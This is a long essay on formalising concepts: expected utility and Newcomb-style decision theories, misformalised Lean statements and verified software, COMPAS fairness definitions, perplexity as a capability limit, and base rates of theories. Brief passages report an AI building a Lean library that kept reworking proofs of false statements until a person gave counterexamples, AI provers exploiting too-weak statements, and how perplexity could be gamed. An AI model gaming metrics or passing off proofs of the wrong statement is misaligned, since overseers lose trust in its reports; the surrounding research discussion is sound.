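The main defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them can be exploited, just as anyone with incoherent beliefs can be exploited by a Dutch book. Suppose Ann prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she holds A, she will pay $1 to swap it for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. This series of trades, called a money pump, leaves her holding A again but $3 poorer.

Allais's pattern allows a subtler one. Suppose Ann holds option C from the ticket table.

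1. She pays $1 to swap C for D, which she prefers.
2. A trader then reveals whether her ticket is one of the first 11. If it isn't, she gets nothing, as she would have with C, and has lost $1.
3. If it is, she now has a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. If she would rather have $1 million for certain, she pays another $1 to swap.
4. She then gets exactly what C would have paid, minus $2.

If Ann would rather keep the gamble in step 3, the trader can give her B at the start instead. She pays to swap B for A, and later pays to swap the certain million for the gamble.

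Ann can avoid the pump in two ways. She can look ahead, see that she will swap back, and decline the first trade, which saves her money but leaves her with C when she would have preferred D. Or she can make a plan and stick to it, as the philosopher Edward McClennen advised. This gets her D, but she has to turn down something she prefers at the time. Johan Gustafsson argued in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that better-designed pumps work even against agents who look ahead. The pump against cyclic preferences is convincing, because it is hard to see what Ann gains from having such preferences. The pump for independence is weaker, since someone might reasonably think that a plan is worth sticking to.

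### Caring about risk itself

In expected utility theory, the only reason to turn down a gamble with a positive average payoff in money is that extra money matters less the more one has. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this has absurd consequences. Suppose someone would refuse, at any level of wealth, a coin toss that loses them $100 on tails and wins them $110 on heads. If they maximise expected utility, they must also refuse a coin toss that loses them $1,000 on tails, however much they would win on heads.

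Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) allows a person to care about how an option's outcomes are spread out, as well as about each outcome. To value an option, we start with the utility of its worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, we add the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) might be p², so a gain with a probability of one half is multiplied by only a quarter.

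Let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², Allais's options come out as follows:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.1² × 2 = 0.02

So the rule ranks A above B and D above C, which expected utility theory can't do with any choice of utilities. Critics object that someone who follows this rule will sometimes refuse free information, and can be exploited by the money pump used to argue for independence. Buchak's defenders think the rule's merits outweigh these problems, because caring more about the worst cases doesn't look like a mistake.

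Others keep expected utility and redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing from B comes with regret over the lost million, so it is a different outcome from getting nothing from D. That regret may well be why people choose as they do. But if any felt difference can make two outcomes distinct, no pattern of choice can violate the axioms.

### Games with no finite value

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the average payoff (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), so the average is infinite. Yet few people would pay even $100 to play.

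In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli answered that the utility of money grows only as the logarithm of the amount. If so, the game is worth $4 to someone who has nothing else. But the problem returns if the prizes double in utility instead of money. The game is then better than any prize it can give, so players should be disappointed whatever they win. The game also violates the continuity axiom, because any gamble that includes some chance of playing it has infinite value.

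Other games have no expected utility. In the Pasadena game, gains and losses alternate and grow so that their probability-weighted sum depends on the order in which they are added. The Altadena game pays $1 more than the Pasadena game whatever happens, so it is obviously better, but expected utility theory can't rank them. Mark Colyvan proposes comparing the games outcome by outcome and averaging the differences, which puts Altadena ahead by $1.

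Another repair is to put an upper bound on utility, which Savage's axioms already imply. But an agent near the bound will then refuse an enormous improvement if it carries even a tiny risk. Some philosophers would instead ignore probabilities below some threshold, but they then have to say what the threshold is, and one can split almost any risk into pieces that fall below it.

### Must a capable agent maximise utility?

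Completeness is probably the hardest axiom to defend. Someone choosing between a career in the army and one in the priesthood may prefer neither, yet not be indifferent. A slightly higher army salary would not make them prefer the army, as it would if they were indifferent. In 1962 Robert Aumann showed how to represent such a person's preferences with a set of utility functions. The person prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher.

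Incomplete preferences can also lead to a loss. Someone with the better-paid army job might swap it for the priesthood, and later swap that for the army job at the lower salary. They have no preference against either swap, but they end up worse off. They can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down.

AI safety researchers argue about expected utility theory because some of them expect future AI systems to conform to it. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to become expected utility maximisers, because agents that don't maximise expected utility waste resources and would have reason to correct themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others supported this with "coherence theorems", a term that covers results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's as well as money pumps and Dutch books. If they are right, we can predict something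 about a powerful AI system without knowing how it was built.

Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that agents who satisfy the axioms can be represented as maximising utility, but not that agents who violate the axioms must lose anything. An agent with incomplete preferences who follows the simple rule above does not. Sami Petersen formalised a rule of this kind the same year. Thornley has also proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown.

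John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that an agent with incomplete preferences still misses out on possible gains. It resembles a committee whose members each have a veto. The members could all do better on average by agreeing in advance that one will give way in some situations and another in others. A committee that made every such deal would act as if it had complete preferences. This is a good argument that some agents would have a reason to complete their preferences, but it assumes that they can foresee the situations and commit to deals in advance, and that nobody designed them not to.

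Rohin Shah had made a different objection in 2018. If utility can depend on the whole history of what happens, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to histories where it twitches at every moment and 0 to all others. So to predict anything, we have to assume that the agent cares about something more specific, such as money or the final state of the world. Defenders reply that people will train AI systems to achieve results of that kind, and that wasting resources will then count against a system. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about training and doesn't follow from the axioms.

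Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that, since rationality does not require global coherence, developers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't fit any single utility function.

### Newcomb's problem

People who accept every axiom can still disagree about which probabilities to use. Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. Ann may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. He has been right 99% of the time about people like her. Let utility equal dollars.

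In evidential decision theory, we weight each outcome by its probability given that Ann performs the act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So she should take one box, and the same holds for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it can cause. In Pearl's models, this means using P(recovery | do(A)) instead of P(recovery | A). Ann's choice can't change what is already in the closed box. If q is her probability that the million is there, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. So on this theory she should take both, whatever q is.

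Those who take one box point out that they usually leave with $1 million. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards people who choose irrationally, and that anyone who found the million in the closed box would have got $1,000 more by taking both.

The evidential theory has trouble with other cases. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Choosing to smoke is then evidence of the gene, so the theory seems to imply that someone who enjoys smoking should abstain, although abstaining can't protect them. Evidential theorists answer that people can notice their own desire to smoke, and that the choice then gives them no further evidence of the gene. This answer handles many medical examples, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement with causal theorists over Newcomb's problem.

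Andy Egan published counterexamples to the causal theory in 2007. In one, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but not if it means dying. Suppose that not pressing is worth 0 to him, pressing and surviving 10, and pressing and dying −100. Before he decides, he thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath. Pressing can't make him one, so by the causal theory it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and he should press. But he is also fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. If 90% of people who would press are psychopaths, pressing is very likely to kill him.

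Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce replied that Paul should take account of what he learns while deliberating. As he leans towards pressing, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse. When he assigns a probability of 1 in 11 to being a psychopath, the two options are equally good. Deliberating this way stops him from pressing without reconsidering, but it doesn't imply that he should not press, which many philosophers think is clear.

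### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory, in 2017. An agent following it treats its choice as the output of a procedure that others may also be running, for instance to predict the agent's choice. It then picks the output that would have the best results everywhere the procedure runs. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect run Ann's procedure, so she should take one box. A smoker may as well smoke, because the gene for smoking doesn't run the smoker's procedure.

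Functional decision theory also differs from both older theories in a case from Derek Parfit. Ann is dying in the desert, and a driver who reads people perfectly will rescue her only if she will later pay him $1,000. If she follows either older theory, she will not pay once she is safe in town, because paying would then gain her nothing. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. A functional decision theorist would pay, so the driver would rescue her.

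William MacAskill gave a counterexample to functional decision theory in 2019. Ann must take either the left box or the right box, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that Ann would take the right one. She has left a note saying that she predicted Ann would take the right box, so the bomb is in the left one. Ann should still take the left box according to functional decision theory, even though she would burn to death and save only $100.

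Defenders reply that people with this policy almost never find a bomb, so they save $100 and die only one time in a trillion trillion. This argument is correct about which policy to adopt beforehand. But MacAskill asked what Ann should do when she can already see that hers is the rare case, and the functional answer to that question looks plainly wrong. Wolfgang Schwarz had similarly objected in 2018 that a kind of agent can do well on average and still choose badly in a particular situation.

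Critics also doubt that anyone has fully stated functional decision theory. If a procedure outputs "one box", it is mathematically impossible for it to output "both", so asking what would happen if it did is like asking what would happen if 7 + 5 were 13. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general account of such suppositions. MacAskill added that there is often no fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure, since that depends on how we interpret their symbols. Defenders answer that causal theorists also relied on counterfactuals before there was an agreed theory of them, and that some cases are clear, such as two copies of one program. That is enough to apply the theory to copies, but a human predictor who guesses well from someone's face may not be running that person's procedure.

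Professional philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one, and most of the others were undecided or said they did not know the problem well enough. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has held as mathematics, but philosophers remain divided over what makes a choice rational.

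## How often does a precise definition miss what was meant?

Philosophers still disagree about what a theory of rational choice should capture, so nobody can count how often these theories fail to capture it. Engineers and mathematicians usually do agree on what a program should do or what a theorem claims, so others can check whether an exact statement matches what was meant. A misformalisation is an exact statement that is well formed but doesn't mean what its author intended.

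### Software with a proof of correctness

To verify a program formally, engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do, and use software to prove that the code meets it. The proof relies on assumptions about everything they did not verify, such as the network and the disk.

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found 16 in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers.

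| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could pass an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

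The missing requirement in IronFleet matters because networks sometimes deliver a message twice. IronFleet's code handled duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, the system still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the gap, and that their understanding of "linearizability", the standard they had set out to prove, did not include this requirement. So even experts in the field read the term in two ways.

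The proofs prevented bugs in the protocols, which are the hardest part to get right and where mature systems without proofs had many bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but all 16 of their bugs occurred where a person had to judge whether a formal description matched something outside it.

### Mathematical statements

Lean is a language in which people and AI systems write mathematics that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows, but it cannot check whether the statement being proved is the one the mathematician had in mind.

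Several recent audits have measured how often a formal statement differs from what was meant. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports a check of every problem in miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems for testing AI provers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 statements, many of them open problems, and an audit of 100 drawn at random from the rest. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the statements of 50 recent theorems in Lean by hand. They reviewed each one in depth, then asked AI models to look for mistakes. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) covers 200 statements of research problems, which AI reviewers compared with their sources.

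| Collection | Statements checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| miniF2F | 488 | More than half differed from the original problem, and 16 were unprovable |
| Formal Conjectures | 100 | 14 were unfaithful, including 4 unprovable ones and 3 weaker than intended |
| Annals theorems | 50 | 11 contained mistakes that human review had missed |
| OpenFrontiers | 200 | 22 needed repair, and 61 still had minor problems at the end |

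The miniF2F figure is high partly because the auditors also counted simplifications, such as giving the prover an answer that contestants had to find. The other three audits found 11% to 22% of statements faulty. Those three figures are not quite comparable either, because half of the Formal Conjectures sample consisted of textbook results and simple tests of definitions.

A typical error leaves a formal version that looks like a faithful copy of the original. In one miniF2F problem, the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3, and the task is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The Lean version expresses the cube root as r^(1/3). Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines such powers to fit with complex numbers, so (−8)^(1/3) equals 1, whereas the cube root taught in school is −2. A negative r can therefore satisfy the condition, and r³ + 1/r³ is then negative, so the theorem is false in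 Lean.

Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 misformalisations. In 48% of them, the formaliser had misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out a condition. In another 35%, the formaliser had overlooked how Lean treats some type or operation. For example, subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The informal text was vague or wrong in only 39 cases (13%). Formalisation does expose such gaps, though. Browning and colleagues found that seven of their 50 papers left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. One theorem's bound fails when ℓ = 1 because it includes the factor log ℓ, which is then zero. Specialists presumably supply the missing condition without noticing.

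In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) wrote programs to search five collections and their many copies for defects. The programs found 398 defects that a computer could certify, such as a statement with a counterexample or a set of conditions that nothing can satisfy. This count is not an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several copies and spotting most mismatches requires understanding the original problem.

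### When an AI proves the wrong statement

People eventually notice an unprovable statement, because every attempt to prove it fails. Two AI provers solved none of a set of 20 defective problems. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the problems, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because an AI can prove it and appear to have solved the real problem.

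In 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 in a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the proof exploited a weaker version of the problem than Erdős intended, and that nobody had noticed the difference until the AI found an easy proof. *Formal Conjectures* gives a milder account, in which the Lean statement contained an unintended extra assumption but the proof did not use it. Both accounts can be right, because a proof can settle a problem as worded even if the wording omits an intended condition. The published wording of problem 728, for example, left out an upper bound, without which the question is trivial.

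Such proofs have become a way to find errors. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run the AI prover AlphaProof on the whole collection. When they inspect its proofs and disproofs, they mostly find conjectures that were formalised incorrectly.

AI systems have been less dependable at judging whether a formal statement matches the original. In Ospanov's study, when a translation system had 128 attempts at each miniF2F problem, an automated judge accepted about 97% of its output, while Lean experts accepted 63% to 70%. With a single attempt, the judge was stricter than the experts. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that survived repeated review by the AI building it. The AI kept restructuring its proofs until a person produced counterexamples. Newer models do better. The ones Browning and colleagues used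 caught 11 errors that a team of specialists had missed.

The question of who checks the statement came up again in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The result implies that no short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a square table of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all the products formed by taking one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant, which is the same sum with some signs changed, is easy to compute.

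Lean checked every step in about 73,000 lines of code. People still have to read the Lean theorem to see whether it is the one in the paper, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the paper and the Lean version, and that Anthropic stated in its repository that no human mathematician had yet checked the proof. So on the day of release, readers had to rely on Claude to have stated the same theorem in both.

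Checking that the Lean theorem matches the intended claim takes far less reading than checking the proof, because only the theorem and the definitions it uses matter, but it still takes care. The paper covers every field (a number system with the usual four operations), including those where 1 + 1 = 0. In those fields, addition and subtraction are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A Lean theorem that the permanent is hard to compute in every field would therefore be false, and the proof needs a different polynomial for these cases. OpenAI released its own proof, with separate Lean code, less than four hours after Anthropic, which makes an unnoticed mistake in the definitions less likely.

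A statement that others wrote beforehand offers better protection. Claude has also proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a comparison tool matched the result to the statement already in Mathlib. Mathematicians similarly used a statement already in Formal Conjectures to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra.

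### Contradictions in formal metaphysics

Philosophers have also used proof software, and it has found errors that careful readers missed. Kurt Gödel wrote an argument for the existence of God in a 1970 manuscript. The argument treats some properties as "positive" and defines God as a being that has all of them. The logician Dana Scott circulated a version that slightly changed one definition, and most later discussion used his version. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave the argument to several automated provers, and one of them, LEO-II, derived a contradiction from Gödel's original axioms.

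Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has. A thing has necessary existence if each of its essences must belong to something. One axiom makes necessary existence a positive property, and others imply that any positive property could belong to something.

1. Consider the property of not being identical to oneself. Nothing can have it, so it trivially implies every property, and it counts as an essence of everything.
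2. Necessary existence is positive, so there could be some x that has it.
3. In that case, every essence of x belongs to something. So something is not identical to itself, which is impossible.

Scott's definition adds that a thing must have its own essence, which blocks step 1. Another program confirmed that Scott's axioms are consistent. But Jordan Howard Sobel had shown in 1987 that they still imply that everything true is necessarily true. Few philosophers accept that conclusion.

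The second case is Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects, which distinguishes two ways of having a property. Sherlock Holmes doesn't exemplify being a detective, since no such person exists, but he encodes it, because the stories describe him as one. For any condition on properties, the theory supplies an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet it. This leads to a contradiction if there is a property K of encoding something that one does not exemplify:

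1. Let a be the abstract object that encodes K and nothing else.
2. If a exemplifies K, then a encodes some property that it does not exemplify. That property can only be K, so a does not exemplify K.
3. If a does not exemplify K, then a encodes a property that it does not exemplify. So it exemplifies K.

Philosophers had known about this paradox for decades, and Zalta's rules for defining new properties were meant to exclude K. In 2017 Daniel Kirchner, working with Benzmüller, rebuilt the latest version of the theory in the proof assistant Isabelle. He found that the rules let K back in through phrases of the form "the thing such that …", and Zalta revised the theory. We can't estimate an error rate from these two finds, because few philosophical theories have been checked this way.

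### Two definitions of fairness

Software that can find a contradiction still can't choose between two reasonable definitions. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica studied COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They compared its scores with arrest records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that its ratings meant the same for both groups. Among defendants COMPAS had rated as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

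The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how these figures are connected. For any group, let p be its base rate, here the share who reoffend. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR (false negative rate) the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

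1. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the program flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them.
2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged.
3. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the FPR.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people differ only in their base rates, and the program has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40% in both.

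| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Raising group B's false positive rate to 40% while still catching 120 reoffenders would mean wrongly flagging 320 people. Only 27% of those flagged in group B would then reoffend.

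In Broward County, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. When groups reoffend at different rates, no program can equalise all three measures unless it never flags anyone wrongly. This is an impossibility theorem like Arrow's, though much easier to prove. ProPublica was right if fairness means that people who won't reoffend are equally likely to be flagged, whatever their race, and Northpointe was right if it means that flagged people are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical risk scores in 2016.

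Both sides also counted arrests as reoffending, which may misrepresent what they meant to measure. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, that group's recorded base rate is too high, and applying either definition would not reveal the error.

### A yardstick for AI capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. To measure ability, they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

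perplexity = e^(−average of ln q),

where q is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If q is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing blindly among four words. Lower is better.

Next-word prediction gives an exact measure of language models that is easy to compute, and scores on it keep improving after models have reached the top score on ordinary tests. But it matches human ability poorly. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models of the time predicted the next word better than people did, though they were far behind people at most other tasks.

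Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, can make it much better at programming without making it better at predicting text. A company could also game the measure simply by spreading a model's probabilities more evenly over the possible next words. This would worsen the model's perplexity without changing its most likely next word or most of what it can do.

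Kaplan's objections concern the link between perplexity and capability. This link is hard to check because AI companies have no agreed description of capability to compare perplexity with. Browning and colleagues, by contrast, could compare each Lean statement with a published theorem, and ask the theorem's authors when the wording was unclear.

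## What base rates do these histories support?

Auditors could report an error rate for Lean statements by checking each one against its source. Theories of truth, knowledge or choice have no such source, but we can still count how they turned out. The count should also include a theory of the word "if" that failed unusually quickly and clearly.

### Stalnaker's thesis

Suppose someone rolls a fair die. How probable is it that if the die lands on an even number, it lands on six? Most people would answer 1/3, since six is one of three even numbers. The logician's "if" gives 2/3, because it makes the sentence true whenever the die lands on an odd number. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, proposed that the ordinary answer holds in general:

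P(if A then C) = P(C | A).

Philosophers agreed about the probability calculus but not about the logic of "if", so Stalnaker hoped to use the calculus to settle the logic. This seemed to work, because the logic he derived from the equation was one he had already developed separately.

In 1976 David Lewis published a proof that the equation can't hold in general. Let A be "the die lands even" and C "the die lands on six".

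1. The equation should still hold after someone learns something new. If they learn C, the probability of "if A then C" becomes P(C | A and C), which is 1.
2. If they learn that C is false, it becomes P(C | A and not C), which is 0.
3. Before they learn either, the probability of "if A then C" is therefore 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C), which is just P(C).
4. But according to the thesis it is P(C | A). So P(C | A) = P(C), which for the die means that 1/3 = 1/6.

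The thesis can survive only in a language too poor to describe three mutually exclusive possibilities.

Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, extended the proof to answer the objections that nobody's evidence ever consists of a bare "not C" and that people never become completely certain of their evidence. The one possibility he left open is that "if" means something different for people with different beliefs. *Stalnaker’s Thesis in Context* (Bacon 2014) showed that a version of Stalnaker's thesis with this feature is consistent.

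Lewis himself had sketched another way to avoid the proof. Schwarz, in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, describes a passage from a textbook Lewis abandoned, in which "if A then C" presupposes A and we work out its probability only among the cases where A is true. For the die, we ignore the odd numbers and get 1/3, which is correct. These "probabilities" avoid the proof because they don't obey the usual rules. So the thesis as Stalnaker stated it lasted six years, though philosophers still work on related theses.

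### Nineteen theories

Each row of the table covers one main attempt to make a concept exact. "Years" is the time from publication to the first serious problem, and 0 means the problem was visible from the start. Expected utility appears twice because people used it for two purposes.

| Theory | Date | Outcome | What decided it | Years | Used in engineering? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
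| Frege's law for classes | 1893 | Overturned | Contradiction | 9 | No |
| Zermelo's axioms for sets | 1908 | Held | Additions, but no refutation | – | Yes |
| Tarski's definition of truth | 1933 | Held | Decades of use | – | Yes |
| Kolmogorov's probability axioms | 1933 | Held | Decades of use | – | Yes |
| Turing's analysis of computation | 1936 | Held | A direct argument, and agreement with other definitions | – | Yes |
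| Expected utility as a description of choice | 1944 | Bounded | Experiment | 9 | No |
| Carnap's single logical probability | 1950 | Overturned | Proof and counterexample | 2 | Yes |
| Arrow's conditions for group choice | 1951 | Split | Impossibility theorem | 0 | Yes |
| Expected utility as a standard of rationality | 1954 | Split | Counterexamples | 0 | Yes |
| Knowledge as justified true belief (Ayer's version) | 1956 | Overturned | Counterexample | 7 | No |
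| Hintikka's logic of knowledge | 1962 | Bounded | Counterexample | 0 | Yes |
| Solomonoff's universal prior | 1964 | Bounded | Proof | 0 | No |
| Feasible computation as polynomial time | 1965 | Bounded | Counterexamples | 0 | Yes |
| Stalnaker's thesis about "if" | 1970 | Overturned | Impossibility theorem | 6 | No |
| Lewis's theory of causation | 1973 | Revised | Counterexample | 13 | Yes |
| Kripke's theory of truth | 1975 | Split | Limits that Kripke conceded | 0 | No |
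| Horwich's harmless T-sentences | 1990 | Overturned | Proof | 2 | No |
| Pearl's causal models | 1995 | Held | Use, and a proof of completeness | – | Yes |
| Halpern and Pearl's actual causation | 2001 | Revised | Counterexample | 2 | Yes |

Someone else could reasonably change the label on three or four rows by one step. For example, Carnap gets a "yes" in the last column because programmers still use his formula, though not for his reasons. Lewis gets one because accident investigators use his test to chart which events a crash depended on.

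Fourteen of the theories ran into problems, nine of them within two years and all within thirteen. Only one problem came from an experiment. The others came from proofs and examples that a critic could in principle have produced on the day of publication.

### Rates and their uncertainty

The success rate depends heavily on what we mean by success.

| Meaning of "success" | Successes | Share | Laplace's estimate | 95% range |
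| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still accepted, unchanged, for its original purpose | 5 of 19 | 26% | 29% | 12–49% |
| Survives, perhaps within limits | 9 of 19 | 47% | 48% | 27–68% |
| Used in engineering | 12 of 19 | 63% | 62% | 41–81% |

Laplace's rule estimates the underlying rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k successes in n cases, which gives 6/21 for the strictest meaning of success. The rule treats every possible rate as equally likely before we look at any cases, and the range in the last column is calculated using the same assumption. If the assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the underlying rate lies in that range.

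Even so, this range understates our uncertainty. The calculation treats the nineteen theories as independent draws, but several address the same concept, and Pearl worked on two. Changing the starting assumption in Carnap's formula from Laplace's λ = 2 to λ = 10 also raises the strictest estimate from 29% to 34%.

These rates also describe theories when they are first published. A theory that has been heavily used for fifteen years without a serious problem is much more likely to hold up than a new one. The heavy use matters, since a contradiction in Gödel's axioms about God went unnoticed for 43 years while few people tested them.

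### Which cases belong in the count?

The rate depends more on the choice of reference class than on how it is calculated. Eight of the theories concern sets, truth, computation or the probability calculus, and four held. The other eleven concern evidence, conditionals, knowledge, causes and choice, and only Pearl's causal models held. So someone considering a new theory of rational belief should probably start from one in eleven, or about 15% by Laplace's rule, rather than the overall 26%. But eleven cases are very few, and one could keep narrowing the class until it contained only the theory in question.

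These nineteen aren't a random sample, either. Textbooks leave out failed theories that never became famous, and adding ten of them would lower the strict rate to 5 in 29, or 17%. But successes drop out of philosophy too. Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* discusses the popular explanation that philosophy seems to make little progress because some of its questions become a new discipline once people find a decisive method for answering them. The table also omits the modern definition of a limit, Georg Cantor's definition of when two infinite collections have the same size, and Claude Shannon's measure of information, which would all have strong claims to be rated "held". Adding ten such successes instead would raise the rate to 15 in 29, or 52%. It isn't obvious which omission is larger.

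The rate also depends on how we count revisions. The table gives Halpern and Pearl's three definitions a single row and leaves out the repaired definitions of knowledge. If we add rows for the two later Halpern-Pearl definitions and for the causal, reliabilist, tracking, safety and skill theories of knowledge, the strict rate falls to 5 in 26, or 19%. Counting each revision separately makes a concept look worse the more people work on it. We could instead count concepts. The table covers about twelve, and someone eventually found a theory that held for five of them (sets, truth in formal languages, computation, the probability calculus and general causation). This rate, about 42%, is a better guide to whether a concept can be made exact at all, but a worse guide to whether any particular proposal is right.

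Whether a theory that works only within limits has failed depends on what we want from it and how well we know those limits. Engineers can tell in advance that Hintikka's logic will give wrong answers about codes, but nobody can say as precisely when expected utility theory will mispredict people's choices. For practical purposes, a theory whose limits are as well known as those of Hintikka's logic is close to a success.

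### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar count. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists later rejected, such as those that explained light by an ether and heat by a fluid called caloric. The pessimistic induction is the argument that our successful theories are probably false, since most successful theories of the past were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* presents it as a challenge to scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true. Realists argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near the truth.

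Magnus and Callender's *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* discusses the charge that both arguments commit the base rate fallacy. To see how the fallacy works in Laudan's argument, suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of true theories and 5% of false ones make successful predictions.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theories proposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True | 10 | 500 |
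| True and successful | 9.5 | 475 |
| False and successful | 49.5 | 25 |
| Share of successful theories that are false | 84% | 5% |

Success is as good a test of truth now as it was in the past. Most of the earlier successful theories were false only because so few of the theories proposed then were true, so their rejection doesn't show that success is a poor guide now. The realists' argument has the same gap, because a successful theory is likely to be true only if true theories aren't too rare among those proposed. Magnus and Callender use this shared gap to explain why the two sides have talked past each other.

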